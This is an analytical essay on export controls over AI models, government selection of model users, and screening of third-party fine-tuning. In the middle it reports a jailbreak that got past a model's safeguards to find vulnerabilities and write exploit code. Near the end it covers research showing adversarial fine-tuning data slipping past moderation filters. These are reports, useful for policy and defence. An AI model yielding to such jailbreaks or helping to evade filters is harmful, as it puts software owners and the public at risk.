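Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen asks a model how to drill the cooling holes in a jet engine's turbine blades. The regulations would not cover an explanation of why hot blades need cooling. They cover only technology "required" for an item, which roughly means the technology that gets the item to the controlled level of performance. They might cover exact drilling parameters that achieve that performance, but not if the same numbers are in a public textbook, because the answer is then published information.

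Since 2022 BIS has controlled exports of technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. A detailed lesson in writing such software could be covered. There are large exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, and a licence exception allows most other exports to most countries. Letting a model explain a flaw to the program's foreign maintainer should usually be allowed, but letting it help a foreign government's hacking unit might not be.

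The theory improves on treating all access as an export because it distinguishes instructions for making a turbine blade from help with homework. It would also give developers a legal reason to block certain answers to certain people. But it is hard to apply, because a developer can't classify millions of answers before the model produces them, and the same question can produce a controlled answer one time and a harmless one the next.

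It is also unclear who the exporter would be. In the 2009 opinion, the customer moved its own data, but a model produces information the customer may never have had, which makes the developer look more like the exporter.

The theory also does not justify closing a whole model. Harvard Law Review argues that answers a model might give in future are only potential access to technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The June order named the models but did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help make.

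### Help with fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a model and sends the new weights abroad has exported them, and it has exported technology if its engineers explain controlled technology while advising a foreign customer. The harder case is a company that improves a foreign customer's model without handing over anything controlled. Three sets of American rules are relevant to this case.

In May 2025, the day after it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a statement about training models for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS considers it a red flag if someone supplies advanced chips or related services to a cloud company for such training. BIS worries that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag obliges the supplier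 to find out more before going ahead, but it doesn't ban the deal. A supplier that ignores one will have trouble claiming it didn't know. BIS also warned that foreign companies that do the training could be added to its Entity List, which restricts what they can buy from the US.

The statement speaks of "training", without a minimum amount, so it seems to include fine-tuning.

BIS also requires US citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States to get a licence before supporting certain activities abroad, even if they export nothing. These activities include work on chemical, biological and some nuclear and missile programmes and, since 2021, military intelligence in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Iran. "Support" covers any service that a person knows may help these activities. An American who fine-tunes a model for Chinese military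 intelligence can therefore break the law without exporting a file, so this rule suits AI services much better than the rules on exports do.

The third set is the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These apply to items on the US Munitions List, such as missiles, fighter aircraft and many military electronics, and to "defense services". Defense services include helping foreign persons design, produce, maintain, modify or use anything on that list, as well as training foreign military units. A US company needs the State Department's approval before it provides a defense service, usually in the form of a technical assistance agreement.

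The State Department's regulations matter for fine-tuning because they apply even to friendly countries, with some exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, and because a company can provide a defence service using only public information. Commerce's rules don't cover open-weight models, since anyone can have them, but an expert who adapts one to a missile battery still needs State Department approval for the assistance.

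Prosecutors have applied the idea to software skills before. In 2021 three former members of the US military and intelligence services agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle charges over hacking operations they ran for a company in the United Arab Emirates. According to the Justice Department, they knew from several warnings that the work was a defence service and needed a licence.

### One ministry, two requests

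A hypothetical firm in Virginia has a contract with Chile's defence ministry, which wants a model that reads its supply records and predicts when each base will run short of food and uniforms. The firm downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it in Virginia and sends the new weights to Santiago.

The firm downloaded a public model, but its own version is private, so Commerce's regulations apply to that version. As of December 2026, no list entry covers such weights, Chile is not under an embargo, and uniforms are a harmless use. The firm probably needs no licence, though it should check who will receive the file.

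The ministry then asks for the model to also read the maintenance logs of Chile's F-16 fighters and tell mechanics which engine parts to replace. The F-16 is on the Munitions List, and helping with its maintenance falls within the definition of a defence service, so the firm should stop and ask the State Department. Labelling the work "logistics" or "non-lethal" gives the firm no protection, even if the label is accurate, because the regulations apply based on what the equipment is.

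A year later the ministry wants the model to help with targeting. The firm's engineers would train it on drone video to rank vehicles on the ground and suggest a weapon for each. This is clearly a defence service, because they would be helping a foreign military use its weapons. They need approval before they begin, and approval for the maintenance work would not cover it. They would still need approval if the firm kept the finished model on a server in Virginia or if a Chilean officer made the final decision. The new weights might also count as military software, in which case the State Department's rules would apply to them as well as to the engineers' work.

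The answer is less certain if nobody at the firm helps. Suppose the ministry uploads its own video to an automatic fine-tuning service, and the firm doesn't know what the video shows. Commerce's cloud opinions suggest that merely supplying computing is not an export. But those opinions don't bind the State Department, and it is unsettled whether automatic fine-tuning counts as "assistance". If the firm screens the training data and finds that it is full of tanks, it can no longer claim it didn't know.

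If the customer were the intelligence branch of China's armed forces, fulfilling even the first request without a licence would be unlawful, because providing a model for counting uniforms would still be a service that helps a forbidden user.

### The rule of 19 November 2026 on remote chips

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips. BIS's new rule targets that trade. It governs computing power and does not make sending prompts to a model an export.

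Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives more than a set amount of computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had let companies ship more than twice that amount to a customer each year as a small order.

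A data centre can come under the rule long after its chips have arrived. Suppose one in Malaysia rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company and later rents it 300 more. The total is now over the limit, and BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. BIS adds linked sites together, so dividing the work between two of them doesn't avoid the limit. Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027.

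Suppliers have to ask data centres for evidence about their customers' owners. If a centre can't or won't provide it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the supplier reports them.

The rule can cover fine-tuning that someone else does for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that computing "for" a Chinese company includes computing rented by someone else who trains models for that company or provides models to it. A consultancy in Singapore that rents 800 chips to fine-tune a model for a Chinese bank would therefore count. So might a firm that runs a model on those chips and sells its outputs in China. In both cases the licence is for the chips, regardless of whose model it is. An American developer that serves the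 same bank from a data centre in Ohio appears to be outside the rule, since it has not sent any chips abroad.

BIS has a firmer basis here than it does for models, because chips are listed items and someone shipped them. Still, WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule. BIS is now regulating how a foreign company rents out computers it already owns. It had told the industry since 2009 that the regulations did not cover such services, and Congress has not passed the law BIS asked for.

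BIS also maintains that some of this was never allowed. Its October 2023 rule barred the export of chips "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now reads that to include chips in other countries if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of their computing power. It advises companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. The 2023 text did not mention remote use, so a company that relied on the cloud opinions has a reasonable defence. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

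### The European Union, Britain and China

Under the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, exporting includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. "Making available" is looser than the American term "release", so a regulator could more easily apply it to a hosted model, although a user who gets only answers has arguably not been given the software. The regulation also controls technical assistance with listed items if it may serve weapons of mass destruction or a military use in an embargoed country. Advice on fine-tuning could count as technical assistance, but the link to a listed item would be hard to show for an ordinary language model.

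Britain's Export Control Order 2008 likewise covers the electronic transfer of controlled software and technology out of the country. Apart from sanctions, Britain controls technical assistance mainly in connection with weapons of mass destruction, so it has nothing as broad as the American rules on defence services. Neither Britain nor the EU has a general equivalent of the deemed export, so a Chinese engineer in London or Paris can usually work with controlled technology that would need a licence in California, as long as the technology stays in the country.

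Chinese law comes closest to covering a hosted model directly. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers services as well as goods and technologies, and it applies whenever a Chinese citizen or company provides a controlled item to a foreigner, so officials would not have to argue that access is a kind of shipment. They can also notify an exporter that an unlisted item or service poses a risk and needs a licence, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter. A separate catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI since August 2020, such as speech recognition and personalised content recommendation. However, China's laboratories publish the weights of many of their best models, and requiring a licence for access to a model achieves little once anyone can download it.

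## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and government selection of users

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, no government had previously used export controls this way to restrict foreign access to frontier models, the most capable of their time. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days. Officials still influence who gets new models and when, mostly through requests to developers, and they have not published the rules they follow.

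### From release to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Mayer Brown's account of the letters describe the main steps, only some of which had the force of law.

| Date | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general release, and a few Project Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Any foreign person's access to either model now requires a licence | Commerce, by legal order |
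| 12 June | Both models go offline for all users, including Americans | Anthropic, in order to comply |
| 26 June | Certain "trusted partners" no longer need the licence for Mythos 5 | Commerce, by a second letter |
| 30 June | The licence requirement ends for both models | Commerce, after Anthropic made commitments |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

The order was an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Its licence requirement applied to foreigners wherever they were, so the letter covered both a Brazilian customer in São Paulo and a Brazilian engineer at Anthropic's offices in California.

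Commerce did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, since an email address and a credit card don't show it. Any account it left open might have belonged to a foreigner. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The company later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer takes to be a response to the order. With that data, Anthropic might be able to keep a model running for Americans if Commerce issued another such order.

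The exemption of 26 June covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of the trusted partners, which were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable stayed offline. This makes sense if officials trusted named, vetted users more than classifiers. The report that had alarmed them described a failure of Fable's safeguards, and the safety of Mythos depended much more on who was using it.

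Not all of Mythos's earlier users regained access on 1 July either. Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad.

### What Amazon found and what weaker models could do

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

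Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. By this measure, the jailbreak gave attackers no added capability. Someone cut off from Fable could have got the same results from Kimi, which the order did not cover.

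Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but it named the models, and Amazon and the government had the original report, so they could repeat the test. Many security specialists also thought the threat was overstated. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) mentions an open letter from more than 80 cybersecurity executives, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) puts the number of signatories at more than 100.

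The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable. A jailbreak that produces easy results in a demonstration might still produce harder ones for someone who keeps trying. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a broad enough jailbreak would give the public the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users. Press accounts at the time described the bypass in roughly these terms. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, says the company that alerted officials feared that the bypass could give access to Mythos's unrestricted abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that the technique enabled only routine defensive work.

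On 12 June, Anthropic said the jailbreak "essentially" consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, it added that the model had produced exploit code. That makes the finding a little more serious than Anthropic first suggested, though it doesn't affect the comparison with weaker models.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but produces more false positives in ordinary coding. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had led Commerce to act, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

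### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Commerce disclosed no specific threat, so its reasons are known mainly from unnamed officials and the law it relied on. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous White House official called the controls "a last resort" and said officials had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration's wider fear was misuse of the models by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A more specific explanation is that a group linked to China might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*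 cautions that this comes from anonymous sources.

Anthropic first complained about the evidence, because the letter gave no details of the security concern and, the company said, officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally. Anthropic had also cooperated with testing before the release, in which American and British government testers, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of attacks.

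Anthropic's second objection was that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, companies could hardly release any new models. It had said at launch that it could not make a model immune to every jailbreak, and it believes no other developer can either. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants this to happen under a statute, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

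Anthropic's objection to the standard is strong, because a rule that every known model would fail can't separate dangerous models from the rest. The government's best answer is that officials couldn't wait for weeks of testing if they believed a hostile intelligence service might soon use the jailbreak. That would justify a short suspension while experts checked the report. It is a weaker reason for keeping Fable offline for 18 days, because Anthropic had said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and testers could have checked that claim quickly.

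### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It can do so when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

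According to Mayer Brown, the order was new in two ways besides the claim that remote access is an export. Commerce had once listed model weights, but it had never treated a model itself as a controlled item. It had also never used these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

The order's worldwide reach is hard to justify under the military intelligence power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for fearing foreign spies. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the order also covered nurses in Norway and Anthropic's own staff. The government could argue that a Chinese agency might open an account through Norway without Anthropic noticing. But the agency could also use an American's account, and Commerce did not restrict Americans' access.

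The power over emerging technologies is a better basis for a worldwide control because it does not depend on a particular use or user. But it is unclear under that power whether someone who only receives a model's answers has received any controlled technology.

Commerce could have used its powers more openly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that do not yet have a permanent place on the control list. Every developer would then know which abilities trigger a licence requirement, whereas OpenAI and Google could not tell from Commerce's letter to Anthropic where the limit lay for their own models.

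### The customer lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, although it was already fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designations there. One of its customers, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers working from Canada. It filed its complaint in a federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026).

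Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also said in its complaint that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

Legion also had to address the fact that Anthropic, not the government, had switched the models off. It wrote that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed only under threat of enforcement. This argument was strong for the Canadian developers, whose access the order directly restricted, but less straightforward for Legion's American staff. The order did not mention them, and they lost Fable because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

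Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion. No judge decided the dispute, so Commerce's theory that access to a model is an export was not tested in court, and the department can use it again.

### What Anthropic agreed to

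In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said he was lifting the controls because of what Anthropic had promised. The company would look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be asked, cooperate with officials on standards and procedures for both its existing models and later ones, and report malicious activity. According to the Atlantic Council, the terms also restricted Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

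Anthropic announced a more detailed set of commitments on the same day:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
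- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Spencer Fane, a law firm that formerly represented Legion, notes that the specific terms of the agreement with Commerce remain undisclosed. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic would break the agreement by, for example, assigning too few staff to joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not define either condition or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

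The threat gives Anthropic a reason to accept later requests even when the law doesn't require it to. It also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company made a choice freely or to avoid another letter.

The Atlantic Council proposes that the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and renew the order with new evidence after 30 days. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which ended sooner. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic and Congress could have compared it with the Amazon report in the first week.

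### An executive order that disclaims licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

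Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would then work with officials to choose those partners. The public release would come after that. Trump wanted critical infrastructure to benefit from early access, and elsewhere in the order he named rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users.

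CAISI already had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and in May it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But CAISI has no power to restrict a model, and the government's role in choosing early users was new.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from a think tank critical of Trump, calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of that promise. Legally, the action and the disclaimer can coexist, because the disclaimer limits only the powers created by that section, and Trump left agencies' existing powers, including Commerce's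 power over exports, unchanged. This legal distinction matters little to a developer, whose model goes offline either way.

### GPT-5.6: a request that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead it began with what it called "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It said the government had requested this. Hours later Anthropic announced the exemption for Mythos 5, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports.

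OpenAI's wording shows that officials knew who the partners were, but not whether they could reject one. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, go further, saying that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen its users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced the limited release as "bad news" and said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

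No published order required OpenAI to wait. The company called a limited release the strongest path to making the model widely available within weeks, which may have been a sound commercial judgement. But Commerce had forced its main competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing the government's request could do it more harm than a short delay. The think tank calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because OpenAI could have challenged the refusal of a licence in court, but it had no such recourse against a request.

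### The July report and the White House's reply

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews republished the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of Project Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. One of CNBC's unnamed sources said that the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future releases of this kind.

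A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official said that all testing and meetings were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The executive order supports neither account completely. It provides for officials and developers to select trusted partners together, but developers take part voluntarily. The word "entirely" was also hard to reconcile with events of the previous month, when Commerce had decided by letter which organisations could use Mythos 5.

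CNBC's source said the White House would control access through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that it had launched that week. Trump's order had only given the clearinghouse the job of coordinating the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Choosing who gets a model would expand that job considerably, but it would make some sense, because an organisation that joins the search for flaws needs a model good enough to find them.

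### The voluntary framework since August

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. The order classifies the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

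OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework at the White House the next day and agreed to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together its contents from sources and press reports. The framework applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but someone familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days of review and should do so when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment where even the developer's employees have limited access to it.

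That last condition could burden companies that use unreleased models in their own research, but it could also make the review more useful, because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer has it.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This omission is practical because nobody can select who uses a model that anyone can download, but it exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most. It may also hurt American open-weight developers if customers come to prefer government-reviewed models. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework's text published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a frontier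 AI bill, wants a civilian agency to run the framework in public.

The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unreleased on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent judgements.

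Events in September prompted his question about other governments. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested the company's earlier models before release. Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had access. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold newer models from the institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* both rely on Politico for their accounts of the request. A senior official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

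This was a request about the order of testing, not a permanent ban. The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which is compatible with the policy if American officials had seen the model first. It is less clear who kept Mythos 5.1 inside the US. Anthropic was coordinating access with the government, but no legal order like the one in June is publicly known, so the limit may have been the company's choice, a condition of its agreement with Commerce, or both.

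Government selection of users has been more visible since October in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, where the company openly shares the work of reviewing applicants with the government. A team that tests power grids can read Anthropic's requirements and prepare for them, but officials have published no criteria for the government's part of the review.

The White House took a different approach on 29 September, when six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord does not settle who may use the models. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it has no enforcement mechanism,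 though Trump called it "morally binding".

Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027.

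## Fine-tuning by third parties: who may do it and how it is screened

The June 2026 dispute was over who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as Anthropic had trained them. A customer who fine-tunes a model, by contrast, gets a new one that the developer has never tested. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a policy brief on customised models that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards even when each training example looks harmless. By late 2026 few outsiders could fine-tune a leading closed model, and companies that still sold the service had to decide which customers and fine-tuning jobs to trust.

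### OpenAI's closing platform

OpenAI began letting API customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in August 2023. According to OpenAI, thousands of organisations soon used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. For instance, a shop could upload fifty customer questions with good answers and get back a chatbot that replied in the shop's style.

OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026, when it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

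According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions were the only models that customers could train on examples of correct answers in June 2026. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can therefore use the result for about a week, unless OpenAI agrees to sell dedicated capacity, as it sometimes does for retired models.

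OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the closure. It told developers by email that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The shop in the example could now include its style guide in each request instead of fine-tuning a model. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, said that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and is too risky, for sellers as well as buyers. Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that monitors AI systems, pointed out that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training models more than ever.

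The explanation is believable, and OpenAI did not mention safety. But the closure also relieves the company of screening other people's training data. Better prompts may not replace what some customers lose. One of them complained on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, that the decision hurt the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

### Microsoft and the other clouds

Customers can still fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells them on its Foundry platform. In February 2026 Microsoft told customers that from April it would be the only company offering to fine-tune GPT-4o. It also plans to keep tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running for a year after it stops training new ones. A company could therefore lose its tuned GPT-4.1 at OpenAI in January and use the same training data to make a working model at Microsoft.

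GPT-5 is the strongest OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune on Foundry, and access is more restricted. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that GPT-5 fine-tuning had moved from a preview to full commercial support, but that customers would need approval. The method is reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and OpenAI will remove it from its own API on 11 December 2026. Outside customers who want to fine-tune an OpenAI model thus appear to be limited to a model more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

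Microsoft also lets developers fine-tune its own MAI models, The Decoder reported in June. Microsoft introduced the models alongside a service, described in its *Frontier Tuning* (2026), that applies reinforcement learning to a customer's data and working methods. Training takes place inside the customer's "compliance boundary", the part of the cloud where the customer's security and privacy rules apply. At first, customers could get the service only by working with Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft widened the private preview on 18 November and named the accounting firm EY as one user (Microsoft, 2026).

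Sawers reported in May that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's Bedrock, but he did not specify which versions. The Claude model that Anthropic opened to fine-tuning on Bedrock in 2024 was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that is now several generations old. CIO (2026) also mentions Nova Forge, Amazon's service for customising its Nova models, in connection with Frontier Tuning.

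| Service | Closed models that customers can tune | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Customers still active in July 2026, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, o4-mini | Azure customers |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Microsoft Frontier Tuning | Models tuned on the customer's own work | Members of a private preview |
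| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Business customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude | Business customers |

The entries for Google, Amazon and the older models on Foundry are as of May 2026. Foundry also offers fine-tuning for some open-weight models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, but anyone can download these and train them elsewhere without Microsoft's checks.

### Variants that the developer trains

A developer can also give professionals a modified model without letting them modify it themselves. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, the variant that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI knows what is in the training data and has only one variant to test, whereas users of its self-service platform produced hundreds of thousands. It can also correct or withdraw the variant for everyone at once.

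Such a variant is permissive by design, which is a drawback for safety. In April 2026 OpenAI expected its existing kinds of safeguards to be enough for more powerful general models, but wrote that models deliberately made more permissive would need "more restrictive deployments". It therefore warned that zero data retention might not be available to users of the permissive models.

The drawback for the customer is that only the developer chooses what the variant is trained on. A bank can use GPT-5.4-Cyber to reverse-engineer a piece of malware, but it cannot train the model on ten years of its own fraud cases. It can include some of those cases in a prompt, which will often be enough if OpenAI is right about prompts. The developer also decides which professions get a variant. OpenAI made one for security specialists, while the bank's fraud department has to use the general model.

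Governments get custom models in much the same way. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, so it has to do nearly all its screening before delivery. A developer that customizes a model for a foreign ministry may also need an export licence or the State Department's approval.

### Screening the customer and the data

To screen fine-tuning on its servers, a company can vet the customer, read the training data, alter the training process, test the finished model, and monitor how the customer uses it. The customer might be, for example, a small drug company that wants to teach a model which proteins are involved in which diseases.

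Microsoft already vets customers who want to tune GPT-5, and in Frontier Tuning its engineers can ask the drug company what the model is for. OpenAI also sorted customers when it closed its fine-tuning service in stages, but it did so by how recently they had used the service, which has little to do with whether they are trustworthy.

A second check happens inside the customer's organisation. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, ordinary Foundry users can train a model, but only someone with an owner's role can deploy it. This could stop a careless or dishonest employee of the drug company from deploying a model alone, but it would not stop a company whose owner is careless or dishonest.

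The next check covers the training data. Microsoft said in 2025 that it automatically scans uploaded examples and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity level. The customer isn't charged for the failed job and receives a message naming the categories of harmful content, such as violence or self-harm, so an honest customer can remove the offending examples.

Such filters are weak because they judge examples one at a time. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran the training data from eight published attacks through OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful text. The service flagged nothing in most of the eight datasets. It flagged the most examples in two datasets that contained ordinary questions and answers from a public Nvidia collection. It flagged almost 11% of that harmless collection, including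 a passage reflecting on death. In one of these two datasets, 1% of the examples belonged to the attack, and the service missed all of them.

The drug company's records describe fatal diseases throughout, so a filter that flags mentions of death could stop its fine-tuning job before training starts if the threshold is strict. A looser threshold would let the job through but would be even less effective against the eight attacks.

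### Changing the training process

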